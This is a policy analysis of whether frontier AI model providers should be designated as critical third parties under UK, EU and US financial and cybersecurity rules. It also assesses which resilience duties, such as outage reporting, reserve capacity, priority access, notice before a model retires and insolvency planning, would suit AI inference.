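In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. It also accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance.

During its inquiry, the Treasury Committee had asked AI companies how designation would affect them, in its letter *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. Radmore's *AI providers respond to Treasury Committee* reports that the largest companies expected designation and supported the regime, but warned against duplicating other oversight. Some smaller companies, and some that did not focus on finance, did not expect to be designated. Anthropic mentioned a version of Claude that it had launched for financial firms, while Meta said it had no specific strategy for the sector. Meta's answer may matter little,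 because a bank that runs a downloaded Meta model on its own machines can keep using it when Meta's systems fail.

The authorities' replies appeared on 16 April. The Treasury said it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first designation decisions in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). It did not promise that any of those decisions would designate an AI company. All the authorities rejected the criticism that they were taking a "wait and see" approach, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026).

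The Bank of England gave the most specific reply. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) wrote that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure of its AI services would threaten financial stability. But she reported that financial firms did not yet seem to be using generative AI or agents in a way that posed a systemic risk, though the Bank thought this could change rapidly. In the Bank's view, then, existing law could already reach a company like Anthropic, but designation was not yet justified.

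The Treasury's decisions so far have satisfied the committee on cloud providers but apparently not on AI companies. In July the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, spoke of designating AI companies only as a later possibility.

### The forecast for 2030

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), written for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), predicts that banks will become considerably more dependent on AI. It drew on 140 written submissions to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The law firm HSF Kramer summarises the review as predicting that much critical financial infrastructure will run on AI by 2030.

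Mills considers how five sets of rules would cope as AI takes over more work. At level 1, where staff use AI as a tool, four of the five work well. The exception is operational resilience, the rules on keeping services running, because even simple uses make many firms depend on the same few providers. At level 4, where AI prepares an action and a person authorises it, one failure could disrupt several firms at once. At level 5, where AI acts within agreed limits while a person watches, a failure could spread through markets faster than the authorities can organise a response.

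According to Mills, the UK regime can already cover AI providers that meet its test, because the regime applies regardless of technology. But it covers only systemic problems, so he recommends that the FCA consider asking the government for broader powers. He also suggests that the authorities prepare a joint plan for an incident in which many firms lose the same AI service, and rehearse it with counterparts abroad.

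The 2030 forecast could easily be too high or too low. More than 20 frontier models appeared between late 2025, when Mills started work on the review, and July 2026, when he published it.

### Applying the British test

Designation under the British test depends on how material a supplier's services are, how many firms use them and of what types, and whether a failure of those services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it.

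How material a model is depends on what banks do with it. If a bank uses Claude to summarise meetings and Claude fails, staff can take notes instead. Another bank might let an agent built on Claude decide which card payments to block as fraudulent. If that agent stops, the bank has to approve every payment, refuse every payment or return to an older system.

The bank's own limit on how long card payments may stop would show how serious this is. If the limit is two hours and the older system takes three hours to start, the bank depends on Claude for something essential. Anthropic's outage on the night of 24 August lasted 2 hours and 46 minutes, which would exceed that limit.

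Counting the firms is harder. Mills warns that regulators may have only a limited view of how concentrated model provision is. The Bank and the FCA survey firms' use of AI every two years, which is slow for this purpose. From 18 March 2027, firms covered by new reporting rules will have to keep registers of their material suppliers and submit them annually. The FCA has indicated that the registers will help it find candidates for designation, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

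To judge the threat to financial stability, regulators could ask several large banks to rehearse losing access to Claude on the same afternoon. If each bank has a fallback that works without an AI model, there is little case for designating Anthropic. The case is much stronger if the banks all switch to GPT-6 Astra at once and OpenAI lacks the capacity to serve them.

AWS has already met the test for designation, but its designation does not automatically cover inference. HM Treasury designates a company as a whole, then tells it in writing which of its services are material. The regulators oversee only the systemic services the company provides to the financial sector, and they periodically review the list of material services. If banks began making payment decisions with models on Amazon Bedrock, the regulators could add Bedrock to that list without a new designation. Google's Gemini could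 come under oversight in the same way.

Anthropic's own service would need a new designation. Two banks could both say they buy Claude from Amazon but use different services. The first uses Bedrock, where AWS runs the model, so AWS's duties could cover everything from login to the model's answer. The second uses Claude Platform on AWS, where AWS handles login and billing but Anthropic runs the serving software. If that software fails, Anthropic has to fix it, but AWS is the company that answers to British regulators.

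This gap matters because many failures are unrelated to the cloud host. Four of the main outages of 2026 began in OpenAI's or Anthropic's own login or serving systems, so better oversight of Amazon, Google or Microsoft would not have prevented them.

### Applying the EU's four criteria

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers suppliers of digital services, and a model that banks reach over the internet fits that description. AWS has met all four criteria, since the EU's supervisors designated it in 2025. For Anthropic, the evidence would have to come mainly from the registers that financial firms keep:

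| Criterion | Evidence that would satisfy it | Difficulty for a model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a large failure | At least 10% of a category of firms, with at least 10% of its assets, use the model for critical functions | Drafting and search may not count as critical |
| Importance of the firms | Systemically important banks are among those users | Little, if the largest banks are customers |
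| Reliance for critical functions | Registers link the model to payments, lending or trading | Banks that buy through a cloud may list only the cloud |
| Difficulty of replacement | Firms report that switching would be slow or impossible | Rivals exist, so each bank may call the model replaceable |

Suppose the EU has 5,000 banks and 600 of them use Claude, 400 to draft documents and 200 to decide on loans. Then 12% of banks are customers, but only 4% use Claude for something critical. If those 200 banks also hold less than a tenth of the sector's assets, Anthropic passes neither threshold.

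Suppose all 600 use Claude to decide on loans, but half of them buy it through Bedrock. Their contracts are with AWS, so only 300 registers, or 6%, name Anthropic as the direct supplier. The other 300 may or may not list Anthropic as a subcontractor. This is a realistic problem, since nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud partners.

Whether those 300 registers are misleading depends on what goes wrong. AWS itself runs Claude on Bedrock, so a failure of Anthropic's login system wouldn't necessarily affect these banks, and AWS is the right company to list for that kind of failure. But if Anthropic found a dangerous flaw in the model and withdrew it everywhere, all 600 banks would lose it.

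The registers may also understate how hard it is to replace a model, because each bank answers only for itself. A bank could truthfully write that it would complete an orderly move to another model within a week. But if 600 banks gave that answer and then all had to move at once in an emergency, they would compete for the same spare chips, and they could all take longer than a week.

The second stage of the EU's assessment lets supervisors use their judgement, so they could correct for this, but they would need to know how much spare capacity the other model providers have.

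### The EU statement on frontier AI

The European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's three financial supervisors, published *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* on 31 July 2026. The statement deals with frontier AI mainly as a tool for attackers, warning that AI could quickly find flaws in software and exploit single points of failure that many firms share. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's whole financial system, issued a similar warning in June.

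The supervisors advise firms to keep complete inventories of their technology, including APIs and AI components. They also suggest planning for several systems to fail at once and keeping backups from being exposed to the same risks as the main systems. A bank that took these steps to guard against hackers would also be better prepared for an ordinary outage at Anthropic. But the supervisors do not discuss what a bank should do when its model provider goes down.

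They have also asked relevant designated suppliers how they are managing the new risks, and expect to examine this in 2027. Amazon and Microsoft therefore face questions about AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic won't unless the EU designates them.

Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* explains that the statement places no new legal duties on suppliers. The paper predicts that the pressure will come through contracts, as banks ask model providers about their backup arrangements, incident reports and subcontractors. As with American electricity rules that reach suppliers through their customers, this will probably work better for large banks than for small ones.

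### Laws that cover more than finance

The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law adopted in 2022, covers companies in many sectors by type, much as American telecom rules cover anyone who performs certain functions for emergency calls. The types include cloud services and data centres, generally if the company has at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover. No authority has to show that the company's failure would seriously harm anyone.

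AWS is clearly covered. Anthropic's position is less certain because the list has no entry for AI models. The directive defines a cloud computing service as one that gives remote, on-demand access to a flexible pool of shared computing resources, and its preamble includes software that customers use over the internet. Claude arguably fits this definition, since every request uses shared chips. A sceptic could object that customers are buying an answer and don't control the computing behind it.

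Under the EU's detailed rules for cloud services, a complete interruption of more than 30 minutes counts as a significant incident, whether or not an attacker caused it. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. If Claude is a cloud service, the outage of 28 April, when people could not reach its website for 78 minutes, would probably have qualified as a significant incident.

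NIS2 requires companies to manage risks, including those from their suppliers, and to plan for backups and recovery. But it has no step at which an authority asks how many hospitals depend on one model or whether they could switch.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill comes closer to that question. In the version the government introduced in November 2025, regulators of sectors such as health, energy and transport could designate a supplier as critical if they found that an incident there could disrupt an essential service, and that the disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. The bill also covers data centres in Britain above a certain size. Many of its duties take effect only when ministers make further regulations.

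A hospital could make a good case under that test if it could no longer discharge patients without AI. But the supplier has to serve the regulated organisation directly. If the hospital buys its letter-writing software from a small company that uses Claude, Anthropic is a fourth party, and the hospital's dependence does not count towards designating Anthropic. The regulator could designate the software company, but it can't repair Claude.

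In the United States, Executive Order 13636 of February 2013 required the Department of Homeland Security to list infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. The department had to notify the owners confidentially and review the list every year. The order prohibited the department from listing "any commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services".

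ChatGPT, as millions of people use it, looks like a consumer service and so falls outside the order. A bank's access to GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify because it is a commercial service, while the exclusion refers to commercial products. A data centre that serves both consumers and banks is harder still, because it is a physical facility and not obviously a product or a service.

Even a company on the list would not have had to build a backup site, because the programme behind the order was largely voluntary. A 2024 presidential memorandum required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to keep another non-public list, this one of systemically important entities. In March 2025 a new administration ordered a review of that memorandum.

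### What "systemic risk" means in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a category for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", but it mainly concerns harm that a very capable model might do while it is working, such as helping someone make a weapon or attack a power grid. A bank that depends on Claude faces a different danger, which is that the model stops working.

The way the Act identifies these models reflects this purpose. It presumes that a model belongs in the category if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, however widely the model is used. A model trained with a tenth as many would not meet the presumption even if every hospital in Europe relied on it.

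The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and may then consider how widely people use it. The Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market. But the Commission uses this figure to judge how far harm from a capable model could spread. The figure doesn't measure whether those businesses could manage without the model.

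A provider in this category has to test its model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't require it to keep the model available or to rent capacity from a second host. An outage that disrupts critical infrastructure could count as a serious incident, but only if the disruption is "serious and irreversible", which would rarely be true of a three-hour outage. A cloud that only hosts someone else's model has no duties under this category.

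### Dependence that the lists miss

Neither financial regime could designate a company that every hospital relied on if no bank did. Hospitals may benefit incidentally when the regulators oversee a cloud. For example, if Google fixes the controllers that start a data center's generators, it protects every customer in that data center. But hospitals would not benefit if Amazon gave banks their own reserve of chips.

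Even in finance, fourth parties (the suppliers of a bank's suppliers) can escape designation. On 18 November 2025, the day the EU published its first list of critical ICT providers, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. Cloudflare was not on the list. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) argues that some unlisted companies could meet the criteria, and that supervisors may reach others by examining how designated companies manage subcontractors. Supervisors could not have reached Cloudflare this way for a bank whose only link to it was through OpenAI, because OpenAI was not designated either. Someone would have had to trace the connection, as Texas started doing for gas facilities after its blackout.

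The legal entity that regulators designate may not control the equipment that fails. In its first four designations, the UK named Irish subsidiaries of Microsoft and Google, a Luxembourg subsidiary of Amazon and a British subsidiary of Oracle. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports a similar concern in the EU, where regulators' control over the clouds could be limited even though the list includes some European subsidiaries. The AWS failure of October 2025 began in Virginia and affected some services in every region. A European subsidiary can answer regulators' questions about such a failure, but engineers elsewhere have to change the software.

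For an American model provider, the subsidiary might do little more than sign contracts, while the parent company runs the login system and decides when to withdraw a model. The regulators' leverage would then come mainly from the parent's wish to keep selling to European banks.

The lists also change more slowly than the companies' hosting arrangements. The EU updates its list once a year. Anthropic began renting computing capacity from SpaceX in 2026, and from early 2027 either side can give 90 days' notice to end the deal. A company could therefore become a major host of Claude and stop being one with barely one update in between.

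The UK has no fixed review date and can act at any time, but a decision usually takes six months after the regulators recommend a company, and another year is allowed for mapping the company's services. If the regulators had recommended Anthropic in January 2026, the map would have been due around July 2027. By then Anthropic expects to have several times the computing capacity it had in January 2026, much of it from hosts added since.

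### The case against designation

If designation makes banks complacent, they may spend less on backups. A bank that believes regulators are watching Anthropic may cancel its contract with a second model provider. The Treasury replies that banks remain responsible for their suppliers. The law is clear on this, but after a failure, a manager may still find it easier to defend the choice of a designated company. Researchers could use the new British registers to test this objection. If designated suppliers gain critical work from banks faster than comparable suppliers do, the objection is probably right.

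Some investors might also think that a government would rescue any company it had designated as critical. That could let Anthropic borrow more cheaply and take on even larger commitments than the roughly $895 billion it already has. The US law that lets regulators designate financial market utilities also allows the Federal Reserve to lend to them in an emergency, but the UK and EU regimes for technology suppliers offer no such loans. If the financial system could not function without Anthropic, the government would face pressure to rescue it whether or not it had been designated.

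That reply exposes a weakness in the British rules, though, because they don't cover a supplier's finances. Regulators could make Anthropic rehearse its response to a data-centre fire, but they couldn't make it rehearse for its own bankruptcy, when the hosts might stop supplying chips because nobody was paying for them.

Designation may also help the largest companies, because they can afford compliance departments and banks may treat their status as a recommendation. In its defense, small competitors escape the duties altogether, since neither regime designates a company before the financial system depends on it. But DORA also lets suppliers volunteer for designation, and a company would have little reason to accept the inspections and fees unless it expected customers to value the status. Britain's ban on advertising designation as official approval helps, but banks can still see which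 companies are designated and treat that as a recommendation.

Cost is a more practical objection. A model provider might have to explain the same outage to British financial regulators, EU financial supervisors and a national cybersecurity authority, each with its own forms and deadlines. The large AI companies' warning about duplication is self-interested but reasonable. British and EU supervisors have agreed to share information and coordinate their oversight, which could reduce the burden if they also accept each other's tests. Extending Amazon's existing duties to cover Bedrock would cost much less than setting up oversight of Anthropic from scratch.

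The supervisors' time is limited too. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* says the EU bodies have about 30 staff to oversee 19 companies, with help from national authorities. Few of them can be experts in both generators and AI serving software. If the EU added three model providers without hiring anyone, it would have fewer than 1.5 staff per company.

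The authorities' most serious reason for holding back is that designation may be premature. If banks still use Claude mostly to draft documents, oversight would cost money and prevent little harm. But the British process takes about 18 months from a recommendation to a finished map, and a bank can move an agent from drafting emails to approving payments much faster. If regulators wait until dependence is plainly systemic, banks will rely on the service for another year and a half while regulators learn how it works. Regulators could shorten that period by asking model providers to supply the map voluntarily now, then decide on designation when the registers arrive in 2027.

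## Which duties from the older regimes would work for AI inference?

Designation matters only for the duties it triggers, and regulators wrote those duties for phone calls, power lines and bank computers. Inference differs from all three because a model can keep responding while its answers get worse, and much of its work, unlike an emergency call, can wait until the next day.

Banks' growing use of AI makes the choice of duties more urgent. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems at British financial firms, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). That figure includes AI from any outside supplier, so the share that depends on a frontier model is probably lower.

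### Reporting outages

American telephone companies mostly measure outages in user-minutes. This unit would work poorly for inference, because one API account may belong to a student and another to a software company that serves 200 hospitals.

Some telephone exchanges connect only other exchanges, so they have no users of their own. For these, the FCC's *47 C.F.R. § 4.9* measures outages by blocked calls instead of users. A company must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and blocks at least 90,000 calls. If it can't count blocked calls, it uses the number of calls it carried at the same hour on the same weekday in the previous 90 days, and the threshold falls to 30,000. The lower threshold presumably allows for redialling, since one caller may account for three blocked calls.

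A similar unit for inference would be the lost request:

lost requests = normal requests per minute × share that get no answer × minutes

If a provider normally answers 100,000 requests a minute, a total failure lasting 78 minutes, the length of Anthropic's login outage of 28 April, would lose 7.8 million requests. That is about a hundred times the 72,000 it would lose in a three-hour incident in which 0.4% of requests fail, like one that affected Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

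Because the normal rate comes from past traffic, automatic retries don't inflate the count. If a hospital's software tries ten times to get one letter, that counts as one lost request. But a one-line question and an agent's long task also count as one request each, so a report should include how many tokens were lost and how many agents stopped partway.

Providers already count requests and tokens to bill for them, so this duty would cost them little. Where a cloud runs the model, as AWS does on Bedrock, the cloud would have to do the counting. To choose a threshold, regulators could first collect a year of data on smaller outages and calculate how much of the harm each possible threshold would catch. The survey of American telephone outages in 1990 and 1991 made the same calculation possible.

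A hospital would benefit more from a quick warning than from a report to a regulator. When an outage could affect a 911 call centre, the FCC requires the telephone company to phone and write to a named contact there within 30 minutes of discovering it. The company must say what it knows about the cause and when it expects to finish repairs, follow up within two hours, and check the contact's details every year. During its London outage in October 2026, Google published its first notice two and a half hours after its monitoring alerted engineers. A 30-minute rule would have given customers about two more hours to switch.

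### Worse answers and changed models

From 5 August to 4 September 2025, a bug degraded a small share of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) also lists a fault that affected two Opus models for 56.5 hours. *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (InfoQ, 2025) describes the bugs as intermittent, which makes them harder to notice. Anthropic logged the problem on its status page under the title *Model output quality* (2025), but a count of lost requests would not have revealed it because customers still received replies.

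Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had a similar problem in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three separate changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how long the tool reasons by default, to make it faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
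- On 16 April, it added an instruction to write more briefly, which made the code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

The changes affected different users at different times. At first, Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Meanwhile, some users cancelled their subscriptions, and an executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", as Fortune (2026) reported. A duty to report within two hours of discovery would have achieved little, because Anthropic took weeks to discover the problems.

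Small losses of quality are hard to measure. In a test Anthropic eventually ran, the instruction to be brief caused a 3% drop. Suppose a provider tests a model on 200 tasks before a change and 200 different ones after it, and the model succeeds at about 70% of them. Chance alone would typically move the result by 4.6 percentage points, enough to hide a real fall of three points. The provider would need about 1,900 tasks each time for a three-point fall to equal two standard errors. Using the same tasks both times would reduce that number.

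Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a fault. Anthropic reduced the reasoning time on purpose and told users, some of whom may have preferred the faster answers.

A public log of changes would probably work better than an outage report. The provider would record the date of every change to a model's version, its default reasoning time, its standing instructions or the hardware it runs on. A hospital whose AI-drafted letters had suddenly become worse could then check what had changed that week. Keeping the log would take little work, though providers might object that it shows competitors how they tune their products.

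Slow service is easier to count. A regulator could count a reply as lost if it takes, say, ten times as long as usual for its length. Any limit is arbitrary, since the acceptable delay ranges from seconds for a call centre to hours for an overnight job. But without a limit, a provider could leave requests in a queue for an hour and report no failures.

Reports also need common categories of cause. Ranganathan and colleagues sorted incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine and operations. Their raters agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They traced most serious incidents to the inference engine, but another study of Microsoft's services, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), found that infrastructure was the main cause.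 The two studies may draw the line between engine and infrastructure in different places, and two companies reporting to a regulator could do the same.

American proposals for AI incident reporting mostly address dangers other than outages. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill introduced in June, would give certain developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to AllMind AI's *US lawmaker introduces bill to require AI companies to report critical incidents*. PYMNTS reports that a broader draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte also covers critical safety incidents. Neither proposal seems to cover outages alone.

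The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that incident-reporting laws depend on how they define an incident. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022, but the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled four years later. Defining a reportable AI inference incident by the number of lost requests would at least set a measurable threshold.

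### Spare capacity

Three hosts run a model and carry 50, 30 and 20 units of its work. To meet the N-1 criterion, they must be able to carry all 100 units after losing any one host. If the largest fails, the other two must carry its 50 units as well as their own 50, so together they need capacity for twice their normal load.

The spare units also have to be in the right places. If the middle host has 30 of them and the smallest has 20, the two can replace the largest. But if the middle host fails, the smallest has only 20 spare units to take on 30 units of work. Putting 20 spare units at the middle host and 30 at the smallest solves this. Each host can then handle 50 units, and on an ordinary day a third of the total capacity is idle.

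Spreading the work more widely reduces the spare capacity needed, because each failure removes less capacity. Six equal hosts would need only 20 spare units between them.

The reserve can also be much smaller if some work can wait. Suppose 40 of the 100 units can wait. When the largest of the three hosts fails, the other two have to carry only the 60 urgent units, so they need 10 spare units instead of 50.

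The delayed work still has to be done. If the large host is down for six hours, 240 unit-hours of work pile up. After it returns, the hosts can handle 110 units and normal work takes up 100, so clearing the backlog takes another 24 hours, or somewhat less if demand falls at night. Work that "can wait" must therefore be able to wait more than a day. A hospital could delay an analysis of last year's admissions that long, but not today's discharge letters.

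Model providers' own research is probably the largest pool of work that can wait. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent four times as much on computing and infrastructure for research and development as on serving customers. A regulator could require a provider to keep its models ready to run on some of its research chips, at a different host from the one that normally serves them. This would delay research and require extra engineering, but the provider would not have to leave chips idle. It would work only if the research chips are in a country where customers' data may go, and if they keep working during the failure.

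A full reserve would be expensive. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $4.8 billion a year to serve customers. If costs rise in proportion to capacity, a 50% reserve would add about $2.4 billion a year and a 10% reserve about $480 million. Customers would probably pay most of the added cost through higher prices.

The main constraint may be the supply of chips rather than money. Epoch AI reported in May that the industry's spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, yet chips were still scarce. Until supply catches up, a provider could fill a 50% reserve only by taking chips from existing work. If it took them from customers, it would have to turn some people away every day to keep capacity free for a rare outage.

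The duty would also have to fall on the company that can carry it out. Amazon can hold a reserve against the loss of one of its own buildings, but only Anthropic can move its direct customers' requests from Amazon to Google.

No regulator appears to have proposed a fixed reserve for inference. The closest existing rule is in British guidance for critical third parties (Bank of England, 2024). When a supplier sets the longest tolerable disruption, it should consider whether its backup site, zone or region could handle a sudden spike in demand. The guidance does not set an amount of reserve capacity.

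Some companies already pay for a reserve voluntarily. Form3, a payments company the Treasury designated in November, says it runs its services on several clouds at once, as Wraight reports.

### Priority access

Providers already decide who waits when capacity is short. They set rate limits, which cap how much an account can send each minute and usually rise with its spending. Customers who reserve capacity go ahead of those who pay by use, and batch services offer a discount to customers who can wait up to a day. These arrangements favour customers who pay more, whereas a priority rule would rank customers by need.

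The American programme that ranks telephone circuits for repair offers a model for AI inference because it relies on government sponsors. A health ministry could nominate hospitals, financial regulators banks' payment systems, and an interior ministry the emergency services. One body would have to rank the nominees against one another, because each sponsor would put its own sector first.

Inference is easier to ration precisely than electricity. A power company usually has to switch off whole circuits, but an AI provider's gateway can check the credential on every request. If a hospital used one credential for discharge letters and another for its newsletter, the provider could cut off the newsletter and keep serving the letters.

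A user with both a priority credential and an ordinary one would have an incentive to send all its requests under the priority credential. A software company with one hospital among its 500 customers might claim priority for all of them, and a bank might describe a trading assistant as part of its payment system. The body that ranks users could limit each priority credential to the amount of inference its owner uses in an ordinary week, and audit a sample of users. Auditors would need to avoid reading patients' notes, perhaps by inspecting the software that sends the requests instead.

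A long priority list can defeat its purpose. Take the three hosts again, with no spare capacity, just after the largest fails. They can carry 50 of the 100 units that customers want:

- If priority customers need 20 units, they get full service. The others share the remaining 30 units, which is enough for three in eight of their requests.
- If priority customers need 60 units, even they get only five-sixths of what they need, and everyone else gets nothing.

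The other customers bear most of the loss. The provider could reduce it by sending their requests to a smaller model instead of rejecting them.

OpenAI already vets some customers by the work they do. According to its *Changelog*, it has offered approved cyber defenders two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, since August 2026. These tiers control who can use powerful hacking tools, but deciding who goes first in a shortage would involve similar checks. A public body should still rank the customers, since a provider might favour its largest ones.

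No government appears to have adopted a priority list for inference. The first such list might cause a dispute between countries, because British and American hospitals can depend on the same chips. Priority would not help during a login failure, when the provider can't recognise anyone's credentials.

### Help between rivals

Canada's telephone companies agreed to carry one another's customers in an emergency. This can work because any modern network can carry an ordinary call. But OpenAI can't answer a request for Claude without Claude's weights, and Anthropic would be very reluctant to hand those to a competitor that could copy years of work. Each extra copy of the weights would also be another target for thieves.

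But Anthropic already rents Colossus 1, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100 chips, from SpaceX, a rival. A company can rent chips without letting their owner use its model weights. Amazon does more than rent out chips, since it runs Claude itself on Bedrock while developing competing models.

Rivals could agree to lend each other chips in an emergency, but this would work only if the borrower had prepared in advance. Its model would have to run on the lender's type of chip, and its engineers would need a secure way to load the weights. Setting this up after a failure could take longer than the outage. The borrower should pay for the chips it uses, and competition authorities would want to make sure the companies did not use the agreement to divide up customers.

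Providers could also accept requests in a common format, so that a hospital could send its letters to another model without rewriting its software, though its prompts would still need work. When a supplier fails, providers could quickly tell one another which one it is.

Britain has adopted a version of this last idea. A critical third party must cooperate with at least one of the groups that coordinate the financial sector's response to an incident. The guidance covers communication and support but does not require competitors to lend one another capacity.

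### Practising a failure together

A critical third party in Britain must test its resilience at least once a year. Its test scenarios should regularly include the failure of an essential supplier, the loss of a building and a disruption during a major update. The company must also name any scenario in which it could not keep the disruption within tolerable limits.

A provider must hold its first rehearsal with financial customers within a year of designation, and another at least every two years. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle therefore have until July 2027 to hold their first.

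The duties to rehearse interruptions and to set a limit on how long they may last would suit a model provider almost unchanged. Anthropic could rehearse a three-hour login failure at the end of the month, when banks are busy. Each bank would find out whether its backup works and whether its own limit matches Anthropic's.

A supplier's limit on disruption may well not match its customers' limits. The supplier must tell customers the longest disruption it considers tolerable, but it chooses the figure itself. The regulators first proposed that suppliers should take banks' own limits into account, but dropped the idea after consultation, according to the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024). A bank that can manage without an AI service for two hours may therefore depend on a supplier whose limit is four hours.

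One supplier's rehearsal also can't show what happens if every bank chooses the same backup. To test that, regulators would have to involve several model providers at once, and some customers would have to send real requests to their backups. Switching 5% of requests for ten minutes would carry little risk and give some idea of whether, say, OpenAI has enough spare chips for Anthropic's customers, which regulators couldn't learn from discussion alone.

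Banks don't have to take part in a supplier's rehearsal, but the regulators say it is in their interest, and many banks need the practice. The trade association UK Finance reports that many firms still struggle to show that they could leave a supplier in an emergency and keep important services running within their limits, often because they have not fully mapped what those services depend on.

Suppliers and participating banks would mainly have to provide staff time. Regulators plan to recover their own costs through fees. Financial News reports that regulators are asking designated companies, and others that might be designated next, for data on their income from systemic services. If they based the fees on that income, a model provider with few banking customers would pay little.

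### Notice before a model retires

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster withdrawal. For example, it announced on 2 June 2026 that the image model gpt-image-1-mini would shut down on 1 December.

The promise covers the API. ChatGPT users can lose a model that API customers keep, as happened when OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March. A doctor who drafts letters in ChatGPT may therefore need a different kind of notice than a hospital that uses the API does.

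Retirement dates can also differ within one cloud. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Azure was retiring one OpenAI model on 31 March 2026 for standard deployments, but on 1 October for several other deployment types. A customer who followed only OpenAI's announcements could have missed either date. A legal duty should therefore fall on whichever company sets the date for that customer.

Six months' notice may be enough for a model that writes discharge letters, but a deeply embedded model could take that long to replace, as DoorDash estimated. Customers should be able to run the old and new versions side by side during the notice period, because notice is much less useful if the replacement arrives on the last day.

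Keeping an old model available ties up chips even if few people use it. When OpenAI announced in 2026 that it would retire a batch of older models, it gave better reliability as one reason, according to *Deprecation notice*. Customers who need a model for longer could pay for the chips it uses, much as American grid operators sometimes pay owners to keep old power stations open.

Telephone companies have a similar duty. In March 2026, the FCC stopped requiring them to file before making short-term changes to their networks, but still required them to post public notice, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted R&O Modernizing Networks and Services* (2026). A rule for AI could be equally light, making the providers' present promises binding and requiring them to explain any faster withdrawal.

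### If a model provider becomes insolvent

In the United States, an insolvent company can often keep operating under court protection while it reorganises its debts. If Anthropic did this, customers would keep paying for Claude, and the host clouds would have reason to keep running it as long as those payments covered their costs.

The service could stop if the money ran out or if the cloud companies disagreed about keeping it going. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own the machines Anthropic uses and, because of its long contracts with them, would probably also be among its largest creditors. One of them alone could withdraw a large part of Anthropic's capacity.

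British rules set no financial standards for critical third parties, but they require each one to plan for the end of a systemic service, including through insolvency. The company must make these plans while it is healthy, and they must cover an orderly end to the service, its transfer to someone else where that applies, and the return of customers' data. If the company fails, an insolvency practitioner can ask the regulators to waive or change the requirement.

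A duty to return data helps a bank that stores its records with a cloud provider, because the bank can move them to another provider. A hospital that uses Claude usually has its patients' notes already, but it doesn't have the model. The British guidance says that a supplier doesn't have to transfer its intellectual property, or let others use it, beyond what an orderly ending requires. Anthropic could argue that an orderly ending never requires it to share its weights, and a regulator could reply that it requires a six-month licence to run them.

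Such a licence would be easiest to arrange with a cloud that already runs the model. Amazon, for example, could keep answering requests on Bedrock without making another copy of the weights, if its contract survived the insolvency. A plan could also name who may fix security flaws and restore the model's safeguards if the original staff leave, because a host that can run a model may not know how to repair it.

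If a provider fails, someone has to pay to keep it running while its customers move elsewhere. Serving customers for six months cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in early 2026 and probably costs more now. A reserve for this purpose could be smaller, since it would need to cover only the gap between running costs and customers' payments. Without a reserve, the public may have to pay, as it did when the British energy supplier Bulb failed in 2021 and a special administrator used government money to keep supplying its customers.

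### The duties compared

These grades assume present conditions, in which chips are scarce and providers keep their weights secret.

| Duty | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting outages to a regulator | Transferable with changes | Lost requests measure an inference outage better than user-minutes |
| Warning essential customers within 30 minutes | Transferable | Needs only a contact list and a quick message |
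| Reporting worse answers as outages | Unsuitable | Providers may take weeks to detect them; a log of changes would help more |
| Full N-1 reserve | Unsuitable | Would take scarce chips away from present customers |
| Reserve for urgent work only | Transferable with changes | Research and other work can wait, so far fewer idle chips are necessary |
| Priority access | Transferable with changes | A gateway can rank each request, but the list must stay short and have limits on use |
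| Serving a rival's customers with the same model | Unsuitable | Requires giving the rival the weights |
| Lending chips and sharing news of faults | Transferable with changes | Works only if the borrower has prepared its model for the lender's chips |
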